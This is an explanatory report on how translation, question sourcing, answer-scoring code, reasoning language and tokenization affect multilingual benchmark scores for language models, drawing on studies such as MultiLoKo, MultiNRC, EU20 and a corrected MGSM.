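Hupkes and Bogoychev's paper defines the sign of the locality effect both ways, but the reported averages show which one they used. Subtracting each model's average effect from its average local score should give its average on the translated questions. With the definition above, this leaves all eleven models in the same order, as the paper says it should. The opposite sign would swap the top two models and move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth place to fourth.

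The questions have no answer options and come without the passage, so a model has to recall the answer. This was hard for 2024 models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 34.4%, with a gap of 35 points between its best and worst languages. GPT-4o had a similar average, 34.0%, but a gap of 49 points.

### What changed with the source of the questions

On average over languages, the source of the questions made little difference. The locality effect was under one point for eight of the eleven models, because large effects in individual languages cancelled out. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions than on the translated ones in one language, and 14 points higher in another. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranged from 21 points lower to 15 points higher.

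The languages also ranked differently by difficulty on local and translated questions. When Hupkes and Bogoychev averaged the scores over all models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. For the three best models individually, it was only between 0.54 and 0.65. Developers who use such scores to decide which languages need more training data could therefore choose quite different languages depending on whether the questions were local or translated.

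It is less clear which ranking they should trust. Hupkes and Bogoychev describe a positive locality effect as a sign that translated questions underestimate a model's performance in that language, which treats the local questions as the standard. Their Tagalog results are a reason to doubt this. Tagalog had the second-highest average score of all 31 languages on the local questions, above many languages with far more training text. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers wrote easier questions. If so, the translated set is probably the better guide to the models' ability in Tagalog.

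The English translations of the local questions help show whether low scores come from hard questions or weak language skills. The ranking in English had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking in the original languages. If weak language skills caused most of the low scores, translating the questions should have changed the ranking more. Much of the order therefore seems to come from the questions and their topics.

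A few languages did move a long way. The Bengali questions ranked 26th from the easiest when the models read them in Bengali, and fourth when they read them in English. Hindi went from 14th to fifth. This probably means that the models had trouble with the two languages and that the questions were not especially hard. Russian moved in the other direction, from seventh to 21st.

In most languages, the models did better on local questions in the local language than in English, even though English is generally their strongest language. The mother-tongue effect averaged 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 24-point effect is an artefact of scoring. In English it wrote long chains of reasoning that the researchers' program could not parse, so it scored under 5% even on questions written in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev therefore leave it out of their comparisons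 between languages.

A small difference in score can also hide large differences in which questions a model gets right. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, it answered only 46% correctly in both. This overlap doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge in one language or fails to understand the question.

The order of the models, by contrast, was the same on local and translated questions. This supports using translated tests to compare models, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The averages ranged from 34% down to 2.5%, so most of the order would stay the same even if scores shifted considerably. The top three models were within half a point of one another, so their order means little on either set. The ranking also uses averages over all the languages, in which gains and losses cancel. Singh and colleagues avoided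 this cancelling by ranking models within each language, and found more changes in rank.

### Human and machine translation

In MultiLoKo, every model's average score was between 0.4 and 5.8 points lower on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. The two sets ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 and only three swaps between neighbouring models with very similar scores. A developer who only wants to rank models by their average over many languages can therefore probably use machine translation.

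Results for single languages depend more on whether the questions were translated by people or machines. The language rankings from the two kinds of translation had a correlation of 0.88, and a language's average score differed by as much as 12 points. In Russian, Swedish and Urdu, models did better on average with the machine translations. One model scored 22 points higher on the human translation in one language.

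This seems to conflict with Sapenov and Savelka's finding that machine translation did not lower scores on PISA items. Differences between the tests could explain this. PISA items supply context and answer options, which help a model understand a clumsy translation. MultiLoKo questions are short, and one may be impossible to answer if the translation garbles a singer's name. The accepted answers are also often names, and a model that gives the usual spelling is marked wrong if the translated answer key uses another. Sapenov and Savelka also tested models that were about a year newer.

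A higher score on one translation doesn't prove that the translation is better. On the culturally sensitive questions of Global-MMLU, Singh and colleagues found that models generally did better with human translations in French, but that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with machine translations in Yoruba. They suggest that the Yoruba in the models' training data was largely machine-translated, so the machine-translated questions resembled it more closely. If so, a machine-translated test would overestimate how well these models handle the Yoruba that people write.

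### Reasoning questions that start in another language

MultiLoKo tests recall of facts. *MultiNRC*, by Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, uses locally written questions to test reasoning. The team worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Native speakers wrote the 1,055 questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. The questions fall into four groups: grammar and usage, wordplay, local traditions, and mathematics that requires some local knowledge.

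The questions on grammar and wordplay would lose their point in English, so they could not be translated. One French riddle depends on *mon chien Michel* ("my dog Michel") sounding like Mont Saint-Michel. Of the 1,055 questions, 475 test something that has no English equivalent to compare with, which limits any parallel set.

Translators put the other 580 questions into English, keeping the logic rather than the literal wording. The table shows the average change in the scores of 14 models, most from the first half of 2025.

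| Original language | Traditions: English minus original | Mathematics: English minus original |
|---|---|---|
| French | −5.0 points | +1.0 points |
| Spanish | +3.5 points | +19.1 points |
| Chinese | +1.4 points | +12.5 points |

Fabbri and colleagues think the models found the background facts for the mathematics questions more easily in English. That explanation fits the Spanish and Chinese results but not the French one, and the translation itself may have made the questions easier. One Spanish question, set in Tijuana, gives the price of a refrigerator as "20 milagritos", slang for 20,000 pesos. Its expected answer requires the reduced 8% sales tax of Mexico's border region. A translator has to decide how much of the slang to keep, and a plainer English version would be easier for reasons unrelated to how well the model handles Spanish.

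The way the questions were chosen could also favour English. Fabbri and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five leading models failed it in the original language. Some of those failures must have been due to chance, so scores should rise a little on any second attempt, including one in English. This would affect the five models used for the selection most. Yet on the Spanish mathematics questions, those models (or close versions of them) gained an average of 18 points in English, while the other nine gained 20. The French questions were chosen by the same rule, but scores on them were barely higher in English. Selection may have inflated the English scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the Spanish gain.

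The rule makes the three languages hard to compare, because it pushes every language toward questions that models of early 2025 found hard, whatever the writers' original questions were like. Models scored lowest in Spanish, but this could be as much because the Spanish writers were better at devising hard questions as because the models were weaker in Spanish. The best model scored only 49% overall, partly because the researchers had removed the easier questions.

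### What each design can support

MultiNRC has translations in one direction only, so the English version is always the translated one and its topics are always foreign to English. Writing questions in both languages and translating in both directions, as in MultiLoKo, allows a better estimate. Suppose a model has a general advantage *a* in English, and that any question has an advantage *b* in its original language, because the wording is natural there and the topic is at home. The model's lead in English is then

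- *a* + *b* on questions written in English
- *a* − *b* on questions written in Bengali

*a* is half the sum of the two leads, and *b* is half their difference. If a model scores 16 points higher in English than in Bengali on the English questions, but 4 points lower in English on the Bengali questions, *a* is 6 points and *b* is 10. Someone with only the English questions would have estimated the advantage of English at 16 points instead of 6.

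This calculation assumes that *b* is equally large in both directions, which is doubtful. Translations into English may be better than translations into Bengali, and a model may know a good deal about American topics in every language. The calculation also cannot separate the effects of translation and topic within *b*. It is better to do the calculation in logits. Even so, a rough correction is better than none, and making one requires both translated and local questions.

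The claim that a model serves speakers of different languages equally well is the hardest of the three to support with any of these designs. Translated questions can help only where people everywhere need much the same thing, as in arithmetic. Local questions come closer to supporting the claim, but "local" is imprecise for a language spoken in many countries, such as Spanish, and Hupkes and Bogoychev did not control which Spanish-speaking countries their questions were about. Examinations do have the advantage of a pass mark.

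| Design | The models rank the same in both languages | A model is equally able in both languages | A model serves speakers of both equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated from one language (MGSM, Global-MMLU) | Yes, though the order may differ on other topics | Yes, for the topics of the source test, if the questions kept their difficulty | No, except for needs that are the same everywhere |
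| Locally written (the local questions in MultiLoKo) | Yes, by ranking the models within each language | No, because nothing matches the difficulty | In part, by showing whether the model knows local matters |
| Written in both languages and translated both ways (all of MultiLoKo) | Yes, with more confidence if both sets give the same order | Yes, with the best protection against favouring one language, if the translations are sound | In part, from the local questions |
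| Official examinations (INCLUDE) | Yes, by ranking the models within each language, preferably by subject | No, because subject and level differ | In part, by comparing each score with the local pass mark |

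## Finding translation errors and measuring their effect

Many translation errors lower scores, but some give the answer away and others make no difference, so counting errors does not show how far off the scores are.

### Kinds of error

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, collected real examples from machine-translated benchmarks. Some of these, along with two from other studies, show the main kinds of error:

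- Changed meaning. In a French version of MMLU, "wrong" as a moral judgement became *faux*, which means "false". A question about whether somebody acted badly turned into one about whether something is true.
- A dropped clause. In a problem that Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, examined, some dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The Bengali and Chinese versions mention only 13 puppies, although the question is about the share of puppies with spots.
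- An altered unit. In a Danish version of a GSM8K problem, Tim lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles, so anyone solving it starts from a different number than the answer key assumes.
- An answer revealed by grammar. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, give an example from Winogrande, a test in which a model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two nouns. Some people fear that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two "was not ruined". In an existing Ukrainian translation the verb has a neuter ending, which fits the word for bed but not the word for blanket. This can easily happen when a program translates the sentence and the options separately.
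- A fault in the English original. One science question says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets", and the German version keeps the mistake. Another has the odd phrase "rate of speed", which the Danish version repairs.

A repaired fault may leave the translation slightly easier than the original. Errors can also affect the answer options, as in a Slovenian version of MMLU where two different options became identical. Occasionally an item is not a translation at all. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that two history items in the Chinese part of MMMLU, OpenAI's translation of MMLU, were entirely different questions from their supposed English originals.

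### How much errors cost in European languages

Thellmann and colleagues studied EU20, which consists of five English benchmarks machine-translated by DeepL into 20 official EU languages. Besides MMLU and GSM8K, it includes ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

Professional translators and linguists checked 225 of the items, 25 in each of nine languages, with one person per language. They highlighted each error, labelled it, rated it as major or minor and wrote a corrected version. They marked an average of about six errors per item, ranging from wrong meanings to bad punctuation.

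Checking all of EU20 this way would be very expensive, so the team tested whether four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a model built to estimate translation quality, could mark the same stretches. They scored each model using F1, which combines the share of the experts' marks that the model found with the share of the model's marks that matched the experts'. A perfect match scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best with 0.55 and found 44% of the experts' marks. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28, and the other three language models scored between 0.13 and 0.23.

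It is hard to say how bad 0.55 is because only one expert worked on each language, so we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.95 on the simpler task of detecting whether an item contained any error. But most items probably did, in which case a program that flagged every item would also score well.

To estimate how translation errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues tested eight open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 on 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The models answered about 59% of the translated items correctly, compared with 73% of the English originals. Translation errors could explain part of this 14-point gap, but so could weaker ability in the other languages.

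Simply comparing translations that contain errors with those that don't would be misleading. A long legal question is probably harder both to translate and to answer, so models would fail it more often even in a perfect translation. A muddled English original could likewise cause both a bad translation and a wrong answer, and DeepL may make more errors in the languages that the models know least. The team therefore fitted a regression that takes these factors into account:

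P(correct in translation) = σ(β<sub>T</sub>·T + β<sub>S</sub>·S + β<sub>E</sub>·E + C)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch model, which turns logits into a probability. T is 1 if the translation has at least one marked error, and S is 1 if GPT-5.2 found a fault in the English original. E is 1 if the same model answered the original correctly. C adjusts for the language, the benchmark and the model. β<sub>T</sub> reflects the difference between translations with and without errors when the other variables are equal.

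With these controls, the chance of a right answer was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower when the translation had an error, depending on which language model marked the errors. For items the tested model had answered correctly in English, it was 6.1 to 10.7 points lower. These estimates are rough. With GPT-5.2's marks, the estimate for all items is 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 10.6. Faults in the English original were associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but the interval for that estimate included zero.

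GPT-5.2 marked 63% of the answers as caused by a translation error. Multiplying this share by 6.8 points gives an overall loss of 4.3 points, so translation errors might account for about 30% of the 14-point gap.

The controls leave out several things. E records whether a model solved the English original but not how easily. A model that barely solves an item in English is more likely to fail it in any other language, and if DeepL also translates such items worse, the regression overstates the effect of translation errors. A rare Lithuanian legal term could be hard for DeepL to translate and, separately, hard for the model to understand, and adjusting for Lithuanian as a whole would not remove this problem. The programs that marked the errors may also tend to mark passages that language models find hard to understand. T counts a misplaced comma the same as a lost negation, so the average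 drop probably combines many harmless errors with a few that make an item unanswerable.

Thellmann and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored without translation errors. Scores rose by about 1 to 4.6 points, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. But the formula uses the same β<sub>T</sub> for all eight models, so removing the errors raises their scores by similar amounts almost automatically. This makes the result weaker evidence for stable rankings than it seems. MultiLoKo provides better evidence, because its models ranked almost identically on human and machine translations of the same questions.

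A translated test's content may affect model rankings more than its translation errors do. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared how 29 models ranked on DeepL translations of MMLU and on locally written tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 means the same order), ranged from 0.89 for tests close to a school curriculum to 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden. That test was also the only one without answer options, which may partly explain the lower figure.

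### A lost phrase that automatic checks missed

An average drop of a few points can hide items that no model can get right. Beesetty gave twelve models machine-translated variants of GSM8K problems in eleven languages, including two versions of a problem that asks what percentage of puppies have spots. According to the answer key, 801 of 900 puppies have spots, or 89%. If a translation omits the words "with spots", 702 of those puppies no longer count, and the right answer becomes 99 out of 900, or 11%.

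All twelve models scored 0% on these items in Bengali and Chinese. Four solved fewer than 10% of the problems overall, so their zeros mean little, but three solved more than 67%. The models' usual answer in Bengali was 11%, which is correct for the text they were given. The test contained no other Bengali items, so a table of scores by language would have shown Bengali at 0%.

Beesetty had already checked the translations by comparing the numbers in each version, which caught some errors. One Chinese item, for example, had lost the statement that eight apartments were vacant in each of five complexes and said instead that every apartment was vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. But this check missed the loss of "with spots" because the number 13 was still in place. Beesetty also tried comparing sentence lengths and counting repeated words, but these methods flagged sound translations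 as readily as damaged ones, because languages differ in how they divide sentences and inflect words. Beesetty found the missing phrase only when investigating why an automated judge and native speakers disagreed about how the models had failed.

Automatic checks that compare meaning can miss errors too. In *When Opposite Premises Translate Identically*, Wang and Hu (2026) took short statements from 71 commonsense questions, reversed them, for example by changing "does cause" to "does not cause", and machine-translated each version separately. If the two translations are identical, at least one must be wrong, which can be seen without knowing the language. In Swahili, three open-weight translation models produced 63, 67 and 113 identical pairs out of 710. In Spanish, none of them produced more than five.

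Wang and Hu then counted how often automatic checks passed both translations in an identical pair, and so accepted at least one error. LaBSE, which turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them, passed both translations in 78 of the 113 Swahili pairs. A back-translation check, which translates the text back into English and tests whether the original and the result imply each other, passed both in only three. In Yoruba, however, where one translation model often repeated the same string whatever the input, the back-translation check passed both translations in all 309 identical pairs.

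These statements were artificial, and some contained odd terms such as "ham_to_cook", so error rates on ordinary benchmark items may be quite different. A check that passes few identical pairs does not necessarily work well, because a check that rejected every translation would pass none.

### Tasks that depend on an exact answer

Translation errors can lower scores much more in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search. In GAIA, a benchmark of such tasks, answers usually have to match the key exactly. For *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had linguists revise machine translations of 165 tasks into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese.

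Some answer keys were wrong. One task asked for a three-letter country code, but in the Arabic key "CUB", for Cuba, had been translated as the word for a lion cub. The key for a German chess task kept the English notation Rd5, so a model that used the German notation, Td5, would have received no credit.

After the revision, the scores of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points. Claude's Hindi score rose the most, from 29.7% to 62.4%. Its English score was 79.4%, so faulty translation had probably caused much of the original gap of about 50 points. But the linguists also made changes that weren't error corrections, such as moving a road trip from the United States to Korea and adjusting the difficulty of some tasks, and these may account for part of the rise.

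Kim and colleagues also found that, after correction, Gemini's outcome (success or failure) changed in 67.9% of the tasks where the question and answer key had not matched, and in 40.6% of those with unnatural wording. The second figure probably overstates the effect of wording, because many tasks had several problems and an agent's outcome can vary between attempts. Still, the difference suggests that someone with little time should check the answer key before polishing the style.

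### English cues in translated text

Translation can also make an item easier for a model trained mostly on English, because the translated text often keeps some of the source's word order and phrasing. Linguists call this translationese.

Lin, Liu and Li tried to measure this effect in Chinese. Their starting point amounts to the following:

score on the translation − score on a natural version = gain from English cues − loss from errors

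A total near zero could therefore hide two large effects that cancel out. Since no natural version of the same items existed, they tried four indirect methods, mostly on a sample of 228 Chinese items from MMMLU:

- They had a language model translate Chinese items back into English. Three GPT models scored 2.2 points lower on the results than on the English originals, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. The loss of English cues could explain this, but so could new errors from the second translation.
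- A language model rated 30 items for English cues. The ratings did not predict where back-translation had changed the score, but it had changed for only one of the items they could use.
- They compared scores on the translated items with scores on Chinese examination questions from INCLUDE. The GPT models did about equally well on both. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated items, but the two tests cover different topics.
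- A language model rewrote 119 translated items in more natural Chinese without changing their content. If English cues had been helping, scores should have fallen. They rose by an average of 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. After two human reviewers had excluded faulty rewrites from a sample of 50 items, the rise in that sample was 0.9 points.

Lin and colleagues classed items as carrying many or few traces of English based on the GPT models' results, not the items' wording. For each item in the first group, all three models had solved the English version and at least one had failed the Chinese version. In the second group, all three had solved both. After rewriting, scores rose by 10.3 points in the first group and fell by 1.5 in the second. Lin and colleagues see this as a sign that natural wording helps where the translation is awkward. But the pattern could appear even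 if natural wording had no effect, because scores in the first group would tend to rise on any new attempt, and the GPT models' scores in the second could only stay the same or fall.

There is little evidence that English cues raised these Chinese scores by more than a few points. But models train on plenty of natural Chinese, so the effect could be larger in a low-resource language, as Singh and colleagues suspected for Yoruba.

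Cues and errors also make it hard to compare two translations by their scores. Yukhymenko and colleagues translated four benchmarks into Eastern and Southern European languages and tested four mid-sized models on them. Average scores were higher than on older translations, by 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.4 points on Winogrande, and they count this as further evidence of quality. The Winogrande gain is fairly convincing, because the new translation hid answers that the grammar had revealed, which should have lowered scores. But the models scored 0.7 to 3.5 points higher on a professional Bulgarian translation of Winogrande than on the new automatic one, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether the professional version has fewer errors or gives away more answers.

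### A checking procedure and where it fails

The following procedure combines methods from several of these studies:

1. Translate the question, the options and the answer key together. This helps the grammar to fit, but a translator may still have to work around a revealed answer. In the sentence about the bed and the blanket, Yukhymenko and colleagues gave all the possible verb endings. Someone also has to decide whether an answer should stay in English.
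2. Make several translations and compare them. In one method that Yukhymenko and colleagues propose, a language model ranks the candidates several times in different orders and then corrects the best one. Changing the order is meant to cancel the model's preference for certain positions, but some of it remained. With five candidates, the second had an average rank of 2.1 and the last 3.9, where a neutral judge would give each position about 3. Ranking also cannot remove an error that all the candidates share.
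3. Run simple automatic checks for the wrong language, missing numbers and answers that appear in the question. Kim and colleagues found a task that should have been in German but was in Italian, with the answer "Honolulu, Quincy" added. These checks will not find a missing "with spots".
4. Give the items to several strong models and flag those that most of them solve in English but fail in one other language. This would probably have caught the puppy problem.
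5. Send the flagged items to a native speaker, together with a random sample of the items that the models solved.

The random sample matters because checking only failed items inflates scores. Suppose a test of 250 items contains ten errors that make an item unanswerable and ten that give the answer away. Their effects on the total may roughly cancel. Someone who checks only the failed items will repair the first ten errors and leave the others, which could make the score as much as four points higher than a sound translation would give. Models will also solve some of the failed items by chance on a second attempt.

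Models can also answer a mistranslated question correctly by guessing what it was meant to say. Peter and colleagues corrected MGSM by examining failures, but this method missed a German problem that said "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" because most models had worked out the intended day. They found the error only by reading the items. They also retranslated items until models could solve them, which risks making an item easier than the original.

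Review by native speakers is the most reliable part of this procedure but also the hardest to arrange. In *Bridging the Gap*, by Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, freelancers translated Winogrande into eight African languages, and a second person checked every item. The checkers corrected 4.9% of the items in Sesotho and 65.3% in Shona, though some of this difference may come from how strict each checker was. Checking cost $9,179, or about 31 cents per item in each language, on top of $15,126 for the translations. For some languages, the team could not find anyone with previous experience. Even after the corrections, at least one of two further reviewers rated 5.3% of the translations completely wrong, although both did so for only 0.2%.

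Because of the cost, many developers rely on automatic checks for most of their items. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), another test for agents, uses machine translations that people did not edit in full, and acknowledges that its automatic quality checks cannot replace a thorough review in each language.

Reviewers can miss errors too, especially in text that reads well. Kim and colleagues therefore trained each linguist individually and had them tick a box for every kind of problem they found. It may also help to show reviewers a model's reasoning after they have judged the wording themselves. One of Beesetty's Chinese reviewers, assigned to judge the model's reasoning and not the translation, noted that the model had treated 702 puppies as having no spots because the text did not mention any.

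## Running and scoring the test alike in every language

More than half of the 17.6-point gap between GPT-5's English and French scores on MGSM came from the program that marked the replies, and a little over a third came from faulty questions. Peter and colleagues at Google showed this in November 2025 by correcting the questions and the marking, first separately and then together.

### Why GPT-5 scored 80% in French

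They first ran MGSM with the prompts and scoring code from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets and benchmarks. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and to give its answer on the last line after a fixed word, such as "Answer" or "Réponse". A program called the answer reader then discards everything before that word, deletes commas and takes the last number. It treats a dot as a decimal point and drops zeros at the end of the decimals. If the fixed word is missing, the reply counts as wrong.

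These rules suit English. But French writers put a space, or sometimes a dot, between thousands and a comma before decimals. Peter and colleagues therefore wrote a second reader, which takes the last number anywhere in the reply. It drops two zeros after a final comma or dot, on the assumption that they are cents, then deletes all other commas, dots and spaces. They also converted Bengali digits into the digits used in English. If the right answer is 2000, the two readers give these results:

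| The model writes | First reader extracts | Second reader extracts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| 2.000 | 2 | 2000 |
| 2 000 | 000 | 2000 |
| 2000,00 | 200000 | 2000 |
| ২০০০ | ২০০০, which doesn't match the key | 2000 |

The second reader also makes mistakes. It would turn 18.0, which the first reader reads correctly, into 180. It would also turn 2.5 into 25, but that doesn't matter here because every answer in MGSM is a whole number. Peter and colleagues advise revising the second reader before using it for any other test.

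They also found errors in the professional translations. The German translation changed "every second glass" at a reduced price to "each additional glass" and "5 less" to "5 times less", and it dropped the "not" from a question about girls who were not in the scouts.

Other faults were already in the English problems. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 (8.8%). One problem, about the time needed to prepare 60 potatoes, didn't specify whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds. In another, about how many fish two people had caught, the answer key included starfish. In a problem about two salaries, the key was $95,200, but the wording led to about $99,077.

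GPT-5 missed only six English problems before any of these corrections. Perhaps it had memorised which reading of an ambiguous question matches the answer key. If so, an ambiguous question would lower a model's score more in translation than in English, even if the translation is perfect.

The table shows the separate and combined effects of the corrections, as percentages of problems solved.

| Model and language | Original questions, first reader | Original questions, second reader | Corrected questions, first reader | Corrected questions, second reader |
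|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, German | 93.6 | 93.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek R1, French | 90.8 | 90.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |

In French, the second reader raised GPT-5's score by 10.0 points, and the corrected questions added another 8.4. English gained 2.0 points, so the gap between the two languages fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems.

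The number format also explains most of DeepSeek R1's surprising lead over GPT-5 in French. On the original questions, the lead was 10.8 points with the first reader and 0.8 with the second. DeepSeek's French replies apparently used a format that both readers could parse.

The second reader changed no model's German score, even though German also uses a dot between thousands and could have caused similar trouble. The wording of the prompts may explain why. The German prompt asks for *die ganzzahlige Antwort*, which can only mean the integer answer. The French prompt asks for *la réponse entière* and the Spanish one for *la respuesta entera*, and both phrases can also mean "the whole answer". That second meaning might well lead a model to write out a sum of money in full, as in "2 000,00 $". French and Spanish were the only European languages in which the second reader made much difference.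 Peter and colleagues kept the same prompts throughout, so they did not test this explanation.

Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, often answered the Bengali problems in Bengali digits, which the scoring did not recognize. It scored 45.2% although it solved at least 86% of the problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, correcting only the questions or only the scoring added 1.2 points, but correcting both added 8.4. Perhaps the retranslated problems contained more Bengali digits, which led the model to use them in its replies. Someone who corrected only the questions might have blamed the model for the remaining errors.

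### What the corrected scores can show

The corrected questions somewhat favour high scores, because when most of the strong models failed a translated problem, Peter and colleagues either had Gemini 2.5 Pro retranslate it until those models could solve it or reworded the English. The effect of the second reader does not depend on these corrections, since it also appears on the original questions.

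After both corrections, the best and worst of the eleven languages differed by 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.6 for GPT-5 and 2.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. English was not the best language for any of them. Smaller models still had larger gaps between English and their weakest language:

| Model | English | Weakest language | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | 99.6% | Swahili, 81.2% | 18.4 |
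| Gemma 3 12B | 97.2% | Swahili, 85.2% | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0% | Bengali, 91.2% | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.6% | Telugu, 90.0% | 7.6 |

These results are much more believable than the first ones. The weakest languages are now those with relatively little training text, and French is no longer among them.

The test is now too easy to show much about the strongest models. GPT-5 gets one English problem wrong and four French ones. That is still a difference of 1.4 logits, down from 2.3 before the corrections, but it depends on five wrong answers and has a typical random error of about 1.1. There could therefore still be a moderate difference in ability between the two languages that 250 easy problems cannot reveal. Peter and colleagues warn that harder tests might still show large gaps. They have published the corrected problems as MGSM-Rev2, but its scores are not directly comparable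 with older MGSM scores because the English wording has changed too.

### Instructions and output rules

A benchmark's instructions need as much checking as its questions, because an error in one language's prompt affects every item in that language. For instance, the Swahili prompt for MGSM contains the untranslated English word "integer".

Some researchers keep the instructions in English and translate only the question. The instructions are then identical in every test, but the prompt includes English that a Swahili speaker's own question would not. This choice can affect scores. "Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners," the 2022 paper that introduced MGSM, found that the models of the time did better with step-by-step prompting in English than in the language of the problem.

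Some instructions about the form of a reply do not work in every language. In *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025) translated IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions that a program can check, into five languages. Some of the 541 English prompts ask for a reply in capital or lower-case letters, but the Arabic and Hindi scripts have no letter case. Native speakers flagged these prompts, and the team removed them from every language, which left 371.

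On this test, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, had a gap of 31 points between its best and worst scores in English, French and Spanish, compared with only 3 points on the reading test Belebele. The ability to follow detailed instructions may transfer less easily between languages than reading, but a checking program also has more ways to fail on such a test than on one with four answer options. The three models that Ojewale and colleagues examined in detail all scored zero in Yoruba on prompts about how to start or end a reply. When every model scores zero, it is sensible to check the translated instruction and the program before drawing a conclusion about the models.

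Exact-match scoring rejects more correct answers in languages with many word forms. A Finnish reply to "Where was she born?" may be *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki"), while the answer key has *Helsinki*. Even a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question can fail to match, because the Cyrillic В looks like the Latin B but has a different character code.

A benchmark's makers can find most such faults with little work. Before the test, they can give the program that extracts answers a correct answer in every form usual in the language and see which ones it rejects. After the test, they can count the replies in each language from which the program extracted nothing. A high count in one language suggests a fault in the program or the prompt. They can also have someone check a few dozen replies marked wrong in each language.

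### The language in which the model reasons

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, not necessarily in the language of the question. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of 18 languages, general-purpose models replied in the language of the question more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models did this much less often, and their reasoning strayed from the language of the question more than their final answers did. A test that appears to compare a model's performance in two languages can therefore have the model reasoning mostly in English both times.

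Researchers can try to set the reasoning language through the prompt or by writing the first words of the reasoning. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared several such methods on the s1 models, which had learned to reason mainly in English. In languages with plenty of training text, scores usually stayed within one or two points of the models' scores without these methods. The choice of method mattered more in languages with little training text. In Telugu and Swahili, the larger models scored 4 to 5 points higher when the researchers used a translated "wait" to prompt further reasoning than when they used stricter methods. The strictest combination of methods kept the models reasoning in the chosen language nearly all the time but gave the lowest accuracy.

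*When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) likewise found that controlling the reasoning language reduces accuracy. It also found that this control often fails. In one test, the questions and the requested reasoning were in Japanese and Telugu, but more than half of the actual reasoning was in Chinese. Researchers therefore need to check which language a model actually used.

The effect also depends on the task. *Building Multilingual Bridges* cites experiments by Tam and colleagues in which keeping models to the language of the question lowered accuracy on tasks that need a lot of reasoning but raised it on culturally grounded ones. This fits the mother-tongue effect in MultiLoKo, where models recalled local facts better in the local language. All these experiments date from 2025, and the size of the losses may have changed since.

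Which reasoning language is fair depends on the purpose of the test. To measure how well a model serves Telugu speakers, researchers should let it reason as it would for a real user. To test whether it can reason in Telugu, they have to restrict it to Telugu and accept that the result may partly reflect how they enforced the restriction. Comparing one model that reasons in English with another that has to reason in Telugu would tell us little about either.

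### Equal text, unequal tokens

The reasoning language also affects how soon a model reaches its token limit, because the same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others. The difference comes from how developers build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. They usually start with a vocabulary of single characters, then repeatedly join the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large collection of text, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary until it is full. Because the collection contains a lot of English, most common English words become single tokens, while words from other languages remain in pieces.

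In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) notes that "meeting" is one token for GPT-6.1, while the Swedish *mötet* is two. The example is a little unfair, because *mötet* means "the meeting". In November 2026, he ran 3,000 parallel sentences through the newest models of nine developers. The first two rows of the table show his results for encyclopaedic text, and the other rows come from *The African Language Tax* (2026), which covers 20 African languages.

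| Language | Tokens compared with the same text in English | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 1.32 to 1.68 times as many | Claude Opus 5.5 lowest, Kimi K3.1 Pro highest |
| Finnish | 1.56 to 2.00 times as many | GPT-6.1 Sol lowest, Kimi K3.1 Pro highest |
| Median African language | 1.88 times as many | GPT-5 |
| Amharic | 7.4 times as many | GPT-5 |
| N'Ko | 8.9 times as many | GPT-5 |

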